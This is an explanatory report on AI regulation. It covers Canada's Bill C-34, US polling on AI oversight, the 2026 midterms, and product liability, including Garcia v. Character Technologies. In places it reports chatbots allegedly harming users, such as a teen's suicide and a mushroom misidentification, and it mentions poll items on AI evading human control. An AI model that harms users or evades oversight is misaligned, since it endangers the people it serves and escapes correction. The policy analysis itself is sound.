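# Public support for AI regulation and resistance to AI safety measures as surveillance

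## Which AI rules are in dispute, and whom does each one watch?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) rules apply to the companies that build AI systems, some to the firms that sell or rent out the chips those systems run on, and some to the people who use the finished service. Legislators and campaigners describe nearly all of these rules as safety measures, but the rules differ greatly in what they let a government or a company see. Much of the dispute over AI safety and surveillance comes from treating them as the same.

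Under a pre-release testing rule, a company must test a new AI model before the public can use it. Staff or outside evaluators give the model tasks, such as planning a cyberattack or explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and a regulator may read the results. The evaluators write every question themselves, so the tests don't use customers' conversations. A duty to report, by contrast, requires a chatbot company to tell the police when a user's messages suggest that the user is about to hurt someone. To comply, the company has to scan what its customers write, judge which customers look dangerous and give the police information about them.

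Canadians have argued about reporting AI users to the police since February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Lior (2026) recounts in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had earlier suspended her account over its violent content but reportedly did not tell the police. OpenAI maintains that the information it had in June 2025 fell below its threshold for a referral, but that it would refer the same account today under its revised protocol, according to *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026). The province sued OpenAI in California in September, and no court had ruled on its allegations when Bruno wrote.

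The federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June, amid the public anger that CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* describes. Under the first-reading text from the Parliament of Canada, a new Digital Safety Commission must issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police of content that suggests a risk of death or serious injury, but the bill doesn't plainly require operators to report it. Another section would let the government impose binding measures by regulation for chatbot users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 1 December 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026).

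### Developers, infrastructure and users

A **developer-level measure** inspects the companies that build AI models or imposes requirements on them. Examples include safety testing, disclosure of test results, and audits. Disclosure requires a company to publish its results or file them with a regulator, so that outsiders don't have to take the company's word. In an audit, an independent party checks whether the company does what the law requires. Two California bills on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or give emotional support, would combine several of these measures. Operators would assess the risks to minors every year and submit to an independent audit, and the auditor would send a report to the state's attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woman says chatbot pushed her son to suicide* (2026).

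Liability rules make developers pay for harm after it happens. Under strict liability, a developer pays even if it was careful. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would apply strict liability to any injury a user suffers from using a chatbot, as National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* explains, but the bill has passed neither house. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits already in American courts against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children.

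An **infrastructure-level measure** tracks AI chips, data centres or cloud customers to control compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues for starting with compute because a regulator can find the hardware, count it and deny access to it. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but large-scale training often needs thousands of specialised chips in one large, power-hungry building, and a few firms control several key steps in making those chips.

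Three infrastructure measures recur in the debate:

- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Regulators usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs. It sits across two levels, since the developer may report its own total or a cloud provider may have to report the customer.
- A know-your-customer rule obliges a supplier of chips or cloud computing to verify who its customers are and to report some of them.
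- Location verification is a technical check on where a chip is, for instance to find out whether a buyer has moved it to a country under export controls.

Sastry and colleagues also discuss creating an international chip registry and monitoring what computing clusters are doing with methods meant to preserve privacy. They offer these as illustrations and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

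A **user-level measure** identifies the people who use AI or observes what they do with it. Use monitoring means scanning people's requests to AI systems for dangerous use. A duty to report depends on it, as do many rules that don't mention the police. For example, California's proposed PAUSE Act would require operators of companion chatbots to have a system for handling "credible crisis expressions", which the California State Assembly analysis defines as statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. Several states have already enacted laws that require chatbot operators to detect suicidal thoughts. Wrigley and Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, point out that such detection often involves processing inferences about a person's mental health, which privacy laws require companies to minimise.

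Age checks are the other common user-level measure. The federal GUARD Act, as introduced in 2025, would bar minors from AI companions and require proof of age beyond a typed birthdate. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Here To Help Or Harm—or Both?* mentions a government identity card as one possibility. Companies cannot identify minors without checking adults too, so a rule meant for minors leads them to collect information about everyone.

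Most of the user-level rules above respond to suicide, violence and harm to children. There are many more like them. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states this year. Catastrophic risk is a different worry. It means the risk of mass death or of loss of control over AI systems, whether through misuse or the systems' own behaviour. But a company looking for people trying to build a biological weapon would scan conversations in much the same way as a company looking for people in despair, and its customers would have much the same reason to object.

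Bills rarely keep to one level. California's SB 1119, one of the two companion-chatbot bills, would require operators to audit their platforms and verify users' ages, according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The pair of bills would also require operators to tell a parent within 24 hours if a child with a linked account expresses suicidal thoughts. The state Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0, but the vote doesn't show whether senators wanted the audit, the age check or both.

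A rule that binds a company can also lead it to monitor its customers. The Epoch Times column *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that in Canada, penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue and unclear duties will lead companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. The column argues for one side, but the incentive it describes is plausible. Lior expects that a duty to act on worrying content might instead lead companies to monitor less so that they know less. The effect probably depends largely on what the law punishes. A company has a reason to avoid monitoring if it is at fault only for ignoring something it knew, but a reason to monitor closely if it is at fault whenever harm follows.

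One section of Bill C-34 provides that nothing in the act requires an operator to search proactively for harmful content. But another requires a chatbot to break off the conversation at once and direct the user to a human crisis service when the user expresses an intention to commit suicide or to kill. No operator can do that unless software reads every message as it arrives. The bill also exempts private messaging on social media from its duties, but not conversations with chatbots, although many people now tell a chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a friend.

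### What counts as surveillance

Surveillance here means collecting information about identifiable people or their activity, whether or not the collection is justified. A wiretap and a brief age check both count, and a person may reasonably support one and oppose the other. Inspecting a company's model does not count, because an inspector who reviews test results, training records and plans for shutting down a faulty system learns about the system and the business. The inspection may embarrass the company or expose a trade secret, but it does not show what any customer typed.

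Constitutional law uses a narrower definition. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable state intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy. The definition here also covers companies, because under most user-level rules the company monitors users and the state sees only what the company passes on.

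Identity checks on cloud customers can record information about companies or about individuals. When a cloud provider verifies a large AI laboratory, the record identifies a corporation, but a record of a two-person firm that rents a few chips in effect identifies two people and shows when they were working. Sastry and colleagues would address this by excluding small-scale AI compute from control altogether, which is the first safeguard on their list. That protects the small firm for as long as dangerous systems need large amounts of compute. They list low-compute models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of their approach, so the protection may not last.

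Audits of a company can also become surveillance of its users. Reading the company's safety procedures doesn't expose users, but sampling real conversations to check whether the crisis system worked does, unless the operator removes identities first. A company can, however, disclose a good deal about its surveillance without adding to it. For example, Bill C-34 would require a social media operator to tell the regulator how many times it alerted the police, in a safety plan that must not contain personal information.

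### What a frame is, and what a poll measures

Advocates can describe the same rule in different ways. In the **product frame**, AI is a commercial product that should meet safety standards and that its maker is accountable for. Maria Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, used this frame when she told reporters in Sacramento that "we need to have guardrails on these products". In the **threat frame**, AI is a danger to public safety, national security or human survival. An advocate can compare a testing rule to a crash test for cars in the first frame, or to an inspection of a weapons plant in the second.

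Treating chatbots as products does not determine whom a rule monitors. The New Jersey bill that would class chatbots as products would also reduce surveillance by limiting what companies may do with chat logs and requiring them to delete the logs within two years. The California bills that Raine was promoting include an age check. Product rules can require such checks, as when shops ask for identification before selling alcohol.

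A framing effect is a change in stated opinion caused by which considerations a message or question stresses. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings, keeping the rest of the question the same, and comparing the answers. If one group reads about safety standards for products and another reads about monitoring to prevent terrorism, they are responding to different policies, so the gap between their answers does not isolate the effect of the frame. Comparing two separate polls is even weaker, because the samples and dates also differ.

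Support is the share of respondents who say they favour something. Some polls measure it with a forced choice, which asks respondents to pick one of two stated options. Intensity is how strongly people hold their view, and salience is how important they rank the issue against others. Support can be high while intensity and salience are low. In a hypothetical poll of 100 people, 80 favour mandatory testing, but 60 of those 80 favour it only "somewhat" and only 3 of the 100 name AI among the issues that will decide their vote, so a legislator who ignored the 80 would run little risk at the next election.

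Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) review the research on public attitudes in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and urge caution in interpreting it. Results depend heavily on question framing, sampling method and timing, and what people think about a subject differs from how they feel about it and what they do about it. The great majority of the roughly 1,800 survey questions in their database, taken from studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, address only what people think. The review also concentrates on North America and Europe. They note that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States or Britain, so majorities in American polls may not hold elsewhere.

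Research has found that the public generally supports AI governance but often has only low to moderate trust in technology companies and governments to do it well. Someone who wants stricter rules for AI companies may not want those companies, or the police, to read more of what people write. A poll that asks only about "regulation" cannot distinguish that person from someone who would accept both the rules and the monitoring.

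Two questions follow for the politics of AI safety. Does support for the same policy change when advocates describe AI as a product instead of a threat? And do people who support "regulation" still support a specific measure when it involves monitoring chip buyers, cloud customers or their own conversations?

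## How many people want AI regulated, and how firm is their support?

About two-thirds of American adults want the government to do more to regulate AI. Several pollsters found similar figures in 2026 using different samples and questions, which makes this estimate safer to rely on than any one result. In February and March, 65% said the government had done too little, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). In October, two-thirds of adults in an Ipsos (2026) poll for ABC News and the Washington Post thought the federal government was not doing enough, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The same month, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) found that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia wanted the government to do more.

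Other pollsters got higher numbers, mostly by asking questions that were easier to agree with. YouGov (2026) offered "much more" and "somewhat more" regulation as separate answers, and 75% chose one or the other. Fox News (2026) asked how urgent it was for the federal government to deal with AI regulation, and 77% called it extremely or very urgent. The highest figure is from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), in which 89% supported one specific rule that would make AI companies publish their safety-test results.

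| Pollster and sponsor | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRS for the Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 Feb–20 Mar | 1,330 adult citizens, mostly online | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
| YouGov | 31 Mar–2 Apr | 1,099 adult citizens | Should regulation of AI change, and how far? | 48% much more, 27% somewhat more |
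| Beacon Research and Shaw & Company for Fox News | 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a voter file | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| Verasight, for itself | 18–19 June | 1,690 adults from its own panel | Should AI companies have to disclose safety-test results for their most powerful systems? | 89% support, 11% oppose |
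| University of Georgia for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 7–15 Oct | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, by telephone | Should the US government do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves? | Nearly 70% yes |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post | 9–13 Oct | 2,545 adults from a panel recruited at random | Is the federal government doing enough to regulate AI? | Two-thirds not enough, 22% about right |

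Support is weakest among Republicans. In the October national poll, 80% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans said the government was doing too little. Commentators usually give the figures for independents too much weight. Annenberg first published a figure of 72% for independents in its spring survey, based on 115 people. A later release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) gives 61% for the same survey, based on 162 people, apparently because the centre had sorted some respondents differently.

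Support has held up over time. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) repeated its question in June and July, 68% said "too little", which was not statistically different from the spring result, even though opposition to a data centre in the respondent's own area rose by 12 points over the same months. Support differs only modestly with AI use. In the summer, 63% of heavy users said "too little", compared with 71% of people who don't use AI.

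All of these pollsters worked in the United States, so their results may not hold in other countries.

### How the wording moves the figure

The AI Policy Institute, an American organisation that polls on AI policy, asked eight questions about oversight of advanced AI in one survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June through opt-in panels, which are online pools that people sign up to themselves. The institute weighted the answers to match the population on gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Five questions made people choose between oversight and something lighter, and the other three each asked whether they supported or opposed a single proposal.

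| Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A focus on safety review | A focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | A light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review of the most capable models | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led safety standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
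| Mandatory safety testing before release | (support or oppose) | 71% | 13% |
| A formal review process before release | (support or oppose) | 65% | 19% |
| Federal national-security testing | (support or oppose) | 59% | 23% |

Respondents preferred oversight every time, which is good evidence that the public favors it. The 78% is weaker evidence of how large that support is. In that question, one option was standards that would prevent the use of AI to make bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control, while the other left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Few people would choose the second option, and lobbyists rarely ask for it. Companies are more likely to propose voluntary review or standards of their own, and when the institute offered those as alternatives, support for oversight was 65% and 62%. Those lower numbers are a better starting point for estimating how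 a real bill would fare.

The alternative offered mattered even more when the institute asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

Opinion on local data centres moved in the same way. When the choice was between a ban and data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% the data centres. When the institute kept the wording of the ban but added "guardrails" to the data centres, meaning safety, security and transparency rules plus some protection for workers, 38% chose the ban and 47% the data centres. Roughly a fifth of voters seem to support a ban only when the alternative is an unregulated data centre. Whether they are counted as opponents of data centres depends on the question.

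A percentage from a forced choice measures a preference between two options, so readers need to know both options to interpret it. The institute is careless about this when it writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails. Those shares match a third question, on which 73% of all voters preferred a regulated data centre to an unregulated one and could not refuse both. When voters could refuse, acceptance was 47%. The guardrails were also a package that included retraining for workers, so the results don't show whether the safety rules or the job protections persuaded people.

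Leaving out "not sure" inflates support too. The four answers to Verasight's question on disclosing safety tests, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100%, so everyone counted took a side. Verasight did offer "not sure" when it asked who should have the final say if the government and an AI company disagree over safety, and 35% chose it, while 49% chose the government and 16% the company. The AI Policy Institute found 71% support for mandatory testing, compared with Verasight's 89%, but 16% of the institute's respondents were undecided. Among those who took a side, about 85% were in favour, which closes most of the gap between the two polls.

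Small additions to a question can also increase support. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports 74% support for regulation by a "bipartisan government agency", in a poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies. The word "bipartisan" is appealing, but Congress may not be able to create an agency that is actually bipartisan.

### When the question names a cost

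Most of these questions let people ask for regulation without giving anything up. The drawback that opponents of strict rules cite most often is falling behind China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey in which the polling firm Change Research put this trade-off to 2,702 registered voters in the first week of April. A majority chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI as a result. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured it than opposed it. A Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 had much the same result.

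Fox News asked voters a looser version of the question in December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. This is weaker evidence than Swartz's because people can want companies to be careful without wanting a law, and hardly anyone likes to say they oppose being careful.

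The China argument probably persuades few people because they rank the race with China fairly low. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Most voters in the 2025 Change Research survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, but when they had to choose between those goals and safety, they chose safety. They might answer differently if the question described a certain defeat, or a military one, rather than a lead that the country might lose.

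Most respondents found the argument that regulation harms innovation persuasive but still favoured five federal proposals on AI, according to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

A third drawback is the patchwork of state laws that companies complain about, which has prompted proposals for Congress or the president to override those laws. In January the polling firm Morning Consult asked about this for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. The question first mentioned an executive order by President Trump restricting state AI laws. In response, 57% said states should be able to legislate so they can address local needs, and 24% said they should not, so that companies don't face a patchwork. The mention of Trump may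 have pushed some Democrats towards the first answer. The AI Policy Institute offered three choices and described them without mentioning Trump, and only 16% of respondents chose to bar states from regulating AI.

But the institute's other numbers don't show strong support for state power. Half of its respondents would let states act only until Congress passes a law, and 20% would let states keep their own rules indefinitely. The institute adds these together and reports that 70% want states to retain some authority. It could just as fairly have added the half to the 16% and reported that two-thirds would let a federal law displace state laws. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked which level of government should take the lead, 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states, and a third were not sure. Most people seem to oppose wiping out state laws before Congress has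 replaced them.

In these questions, every drawback of regulation falls on the country or on companies, and none falls on the respondents themselves, as an identity check or a more expensive subscription would. The China results show that support holds up when the country would be worse off, but not whether it would hold up if respondents were personally affected.

### AI as an issue in the 2026 midterm elections

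Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, and exit polls give some idea of how much AI mattered to them. Exit polls now include many people interviewed before election day. The firm SSRS combines those interviews with others at polling places, and its early numbers are estimates until it adjusts them to the actual results (Edwards-Levy, 2025, *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*). This year's SSRS poll has a sampling error of 0.6 percentage points for the full sample, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

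That poll, with a sample of about 80,000, is the largest source on what voters cared about. Most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). More voters say AI matters when pollsters ask about it directly. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one.

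Over half of voters called AI a major factor, but roughly nine in ten said the same of government corruption, and about as many of the cost of living, according to an overview from CBS News (2026). Voters can call any number of issues major, and almost none pick AI when asked to choose just one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is wary of AI regulation, cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. It also cites a Gallup ranking that put them tenth out of eleven issues. Cato has an interest in making the issue look small, but it also reports that 55% of voters in Ohio and 57% in Texas called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both sets of figures can be right, since voters were asked different questions.

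The same difference explains some high figures from advocates of regulation. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Voters give up nothing by saying so, and few people would tell an interviewer that a candidate needs no plan.

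Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo piece by survey researchers. The measures ranged from zoning rules to outright bans, and Cato notes that 21 of those that passed were in Ohio. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. The link is suggestive, but a single survey can't show that data centres changed anyone's vote. People who already leaned Democratic may have taken up the issue because their candidates campaigned on it.

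Those ballots are also weak evidence of support for AI safety. When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of local life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A candidate could satisfy many of these voters by protecting the water supply, without mentioning tests of AI models.

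It is also unclear which party would gain from acting. In the Ipsos poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, 26% trusted the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. The share who trusted neither was higher for AI than for any of the other twelve issues in that question. Support for AI regulation is broad and fairly steady, but few people base their vote on it, so a legislator takes only a small risk by letting a safety bill die, and a larger one by approving a data centre next to a town.

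### Sponsors, panels and uninformed answers

Organisations that want a particular policy have paid for some of this polling. They choose the questions and can put the best result in the headline. But pollsters with less at stake get similar answers on the general question. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, 65% preferred required review to voluntary review, which is close to the findings of a university centre and a national news poll. In the Fox News poll, which a Democratic and a Republican firm ran together, an even larger share, 80%, put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Sponsorship has probably not created the majority, but it does affect which figures reach the public. The AI Policy Institute, for example, put its 86% for an "off switch" on the cover.

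Opt-in panels raise a more technical concern, because people who volunteer for surveys may differ from those who don't in ways that weighting fails to correct. A margin of error estimates how far chance alone might have thrown off the result of a random sample. The public affairs firm Narrative Strategies (2026) acknowledges in its June poll that a traditional margin of error does not strictly apply to an opt-in sample. The AI Policy Institute still reports a margin of 4.2 points, which is best treated as a minimum.

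Overall support looks similar whether or not the sample was random, but the results by age conflict. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the youngest voters were the least worried, with 41% of those under 35 more concerned than excited about AI, against 73% of those over 64. In the Ipsos poll, which used a random sample, the youngest adults were the most negative. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 65% of those under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. The type of sample can't be the whole explanation, because Fox News also sampled at random and found young voters less inclined to call regulation urgent. The polls also asked different questions, and young people may dislike AI without expecting much from regulators. Until the conflict is explained, claims about what young people want from AI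 policy deserve little weight.

Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, may have raised the AI Policy Institute's highest figures. These all come from agree-or-disagree questions: 86% for a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems, 84% for Congress addressing the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% for not building AI smarter than humans until companies can show that they control it. Support was lower, between 59% and 71%, in its three support-or-oppose questions on testing and review, and only 55% supported coordinating with other countries. Bias doesn't explain the whole gap, since an off switch is also a more appealing idea than a review process, but the figures above 80% aren't directly comparable with the others. Forced-choice questions largely avoid the problem because choosing one option means rejecting the other, and in those the institute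 still found at least 62% support for oversight.

The last doubt is whether people know enough to have an opinion, and the polls do look fragile on this point. In the Narrative Strategies poll, 84% of respondents had recently seen, read or heard a lot or some about AI, but far fewer Americans have followed the policy arguments. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Yet nearly everyone in the same survey had a view on independent review before deployment. Many of them were probably expressing a general wish for someone to check on these companies. That wish is real and can help a legislature decide whether to act, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two competing bills people would prefer after a month of advertising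 against both.

### What the questions leave out

Nearly all of these questions concern measures aimed at AI developers, such as testing, disclosure, independent review and the power to block a release. The AI Policy Institute also asked about export controls, which 61% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported. Export controls limit who may buy chips, and enforcing them may require identity checks on customers or a way to locate chips after the sale, but the question did not specify a method. The institute's off-switch question did not specify a mechanism either. The institute lists licensing computing hardware, cutting off access to a model and shutting off the power at a data centre as possibilities, but people who agreed with the idea did not say which of these they would accept.

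The main polls also left out monitoring of users. That is a large gap, because many Americans already associate AI with a loss of privacy. In April, 63% of voters told Fox News that AI hurts privacy, and 13% said it helps (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Some people will want regulation for this reason. Julie Durham, a Georgia Republican who uses ChatGPT to plan her travels, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that both the government and the companies should be accountable. She was scared by how much the system knew about her and where that information went. A pollster would count her as a supporter of AI regulation, but a law that made the company scan her conversations and pass some of them to the police would worsen the problem she fears.

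Nearly seven in ten of the Georgia voters in the newspaper's poll wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. The poll also had a question about surveillance, though it concerned police cameras rather than AI users. Of the same voters, 51% were against police use of surveillance cameras and 43% were in favour.

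## What follows from treating AI as a product?

The law can treat AI as a product in two ways. A government can require a company to show that a product is safe before selling it, as with new drugs, or courts can make the company pay damages after the product hurts someone, as when a car's brakes fail. Both are developer-level measures, but a person can support one and oppose the other. The AI Policy Institute's finding that people support drug-style review is therefore not evidence that they support lawsuits.

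Review before sale can stop a dangerous product before it hurts anyone, but it needs a regulator that knows what to test for and has the power to refuse approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would create such a power. The draft would also impose a general duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

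Liability leaves the decision to release a product with the company and relies on injured people to sue. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024) argues for combining liability with regulation, as American law already does for drugs. Clinical trials can't catch every side effect, and lawsuits reveal hazards that appear only once a large and varied population takes a drug. She suggests that liability could serve as a stopgap for AI while regulators learn enough to write good rules. However, lawsuits reveal hazards only after people have been hurt, which may be tolerable for a drug's side effects but not for an engineered pandemic.

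### One injury under four legal rules

Suppose a man photographs a wild mushroom and asks a chatbot whether he can eat it. The chatbot says yes, he eats it, and he spends a month in hospital with liver damage. Sharkey notes that an AI system has already put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom. The man could sue the developer under several legal theories. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, contains all the main ones.

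To win on negligence, the plaintiff has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Perhaps its staff never tested the model on photographs of poisonous species, or saw the errors and released it anyway. The evidence is in the company's records, which the plaintiff has to obtain first.

A design defect claim concerns the chatbot itself, not how carefully the staff worked. According to Sharkey, most American courts weigh a design's benefits against its risks. Under the bill, the injured user would have to point to a reasonable alternative, such as a chatbot that names the likely species but never calls a wild mushroom safe, unless the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill would also let a court infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind. This would help the user because even the developer may be unable to explain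 why the model gave that answer, a difficulty that UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses. But chatbots make some mistakes even when they work as intended, and the developer would argue that the mushroom answer was one of them.

To prove a failure to warn, he has to show that the developer knew or should have foreseen that the model confuses species, and that a proper warning would have kept him from eating the mushroom. The company would point to the on-screen notice that the chatbot makes mistakes. It would also argue that the risk of eating wild mushrooms is obvious, and the bill requires no warning of an obvious risk. If he were under 18, the bill would presume that the risk was not obvious to him.

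Under strict liability, the man would not have to prove carelessness, but the bill would still require him to prove that the chatbot was defective and unreasonably dangerous. American law drops even that requirement for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives.

All of this assumes that a chatbot's answer can be a defective product. Sharkey describes a case in which people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. An appeals court threw out their claims against the publisher, ruling that the ideas in a book are not a product. Other courts had held that navigation charts for pilots are products. A chatbot's answer resembles both. Sharkey would have courts ask whether the company mass-produces a thing and could harm people on a large scale, rather than whether the thing is tangible. ChatGPT would then be a product, while a system fine-tuned on one law firm's files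 would be closer to a service.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. In April 2023 he started using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, then rated for ages 12 and over. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months and fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team, and his therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the character.

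Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. According to her complaint, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would allow the claims, so Judge Anne Conway did not decide whether the app caused the death.

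In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she held the app to be a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems. She also allowed claims for negligence, for failure to warn, and against Google for supplying a component of a defective product. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, fears that the component theory would discourage developers from letting other firms build on their models, and so concentrate the industry further.

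The judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, according to a news report published by MTSU.

The company asked for permission to file an immediate appeal. The court refused, partly because the lawsuit attacked the app's design features, according to a student's blog post, BASIS Independent's *Open Letter to Jason Kuo*. The parties then settled before an appeals court reviewed the ruling or a jury decided whether the missing features were defects and whether they led to Sewell's death. Other courts may follow the ruling, but they don't have to.

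### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported the company's request to appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that developers express themselves by choosing how to train and tune a model, and users by steering the conversation. It does not claim that chatbots themselves have rights. FIRE argues that if the First Amendment doesn't protect the result, the government could control what AI systems tell people almost without limit, and anyone who disliked an idea could sue to have developers remove it. The company's own motion relied on precedent that, according to the passage quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, courts have repeatedly dismissed suits blaming media companies for a suicide or a killing.

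Garcia gave two replies. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports the first, that the First Amendment protects expressions of human will and the app's output comes from a system that humans can't fully examine or control. This reply is weaker because developers shape the output deliberately, and readers have rights of their own whoever wrote the words. The stronger reply is that a lawsuit can target the app's design rather than its conversations. A claim about a missing age check, for example, doesn't depend on what the app's characters say.

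Goldman calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. FIRE makes a similar objection to California's SB 1119, which the state has enacted. FIRE argues that limits on session length "might look like product regulations", but that a rule cutting off a conversation after an hour also cuts off lawful speech.

The distinction between a product's design and its output works for some features but not for others. A useful test is whether the plaintiff can describe the defect without quoting the output. That is possible for a missing button for reporting problems, but not for a character that poses as a licensed therapist, because the fault lies in the words. Catastrophic misuse often resembles the therapist case. If a model gives someone working instructions for making a pathogen, the dangerous part is the text. The plaintiff could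 still blame the lack of testing or safeguards, and FIRE accepts that the First Amendment has narrow exceptions, but *Garcia* offers little guidance on such a case.

### Bills in America and rules in Europe

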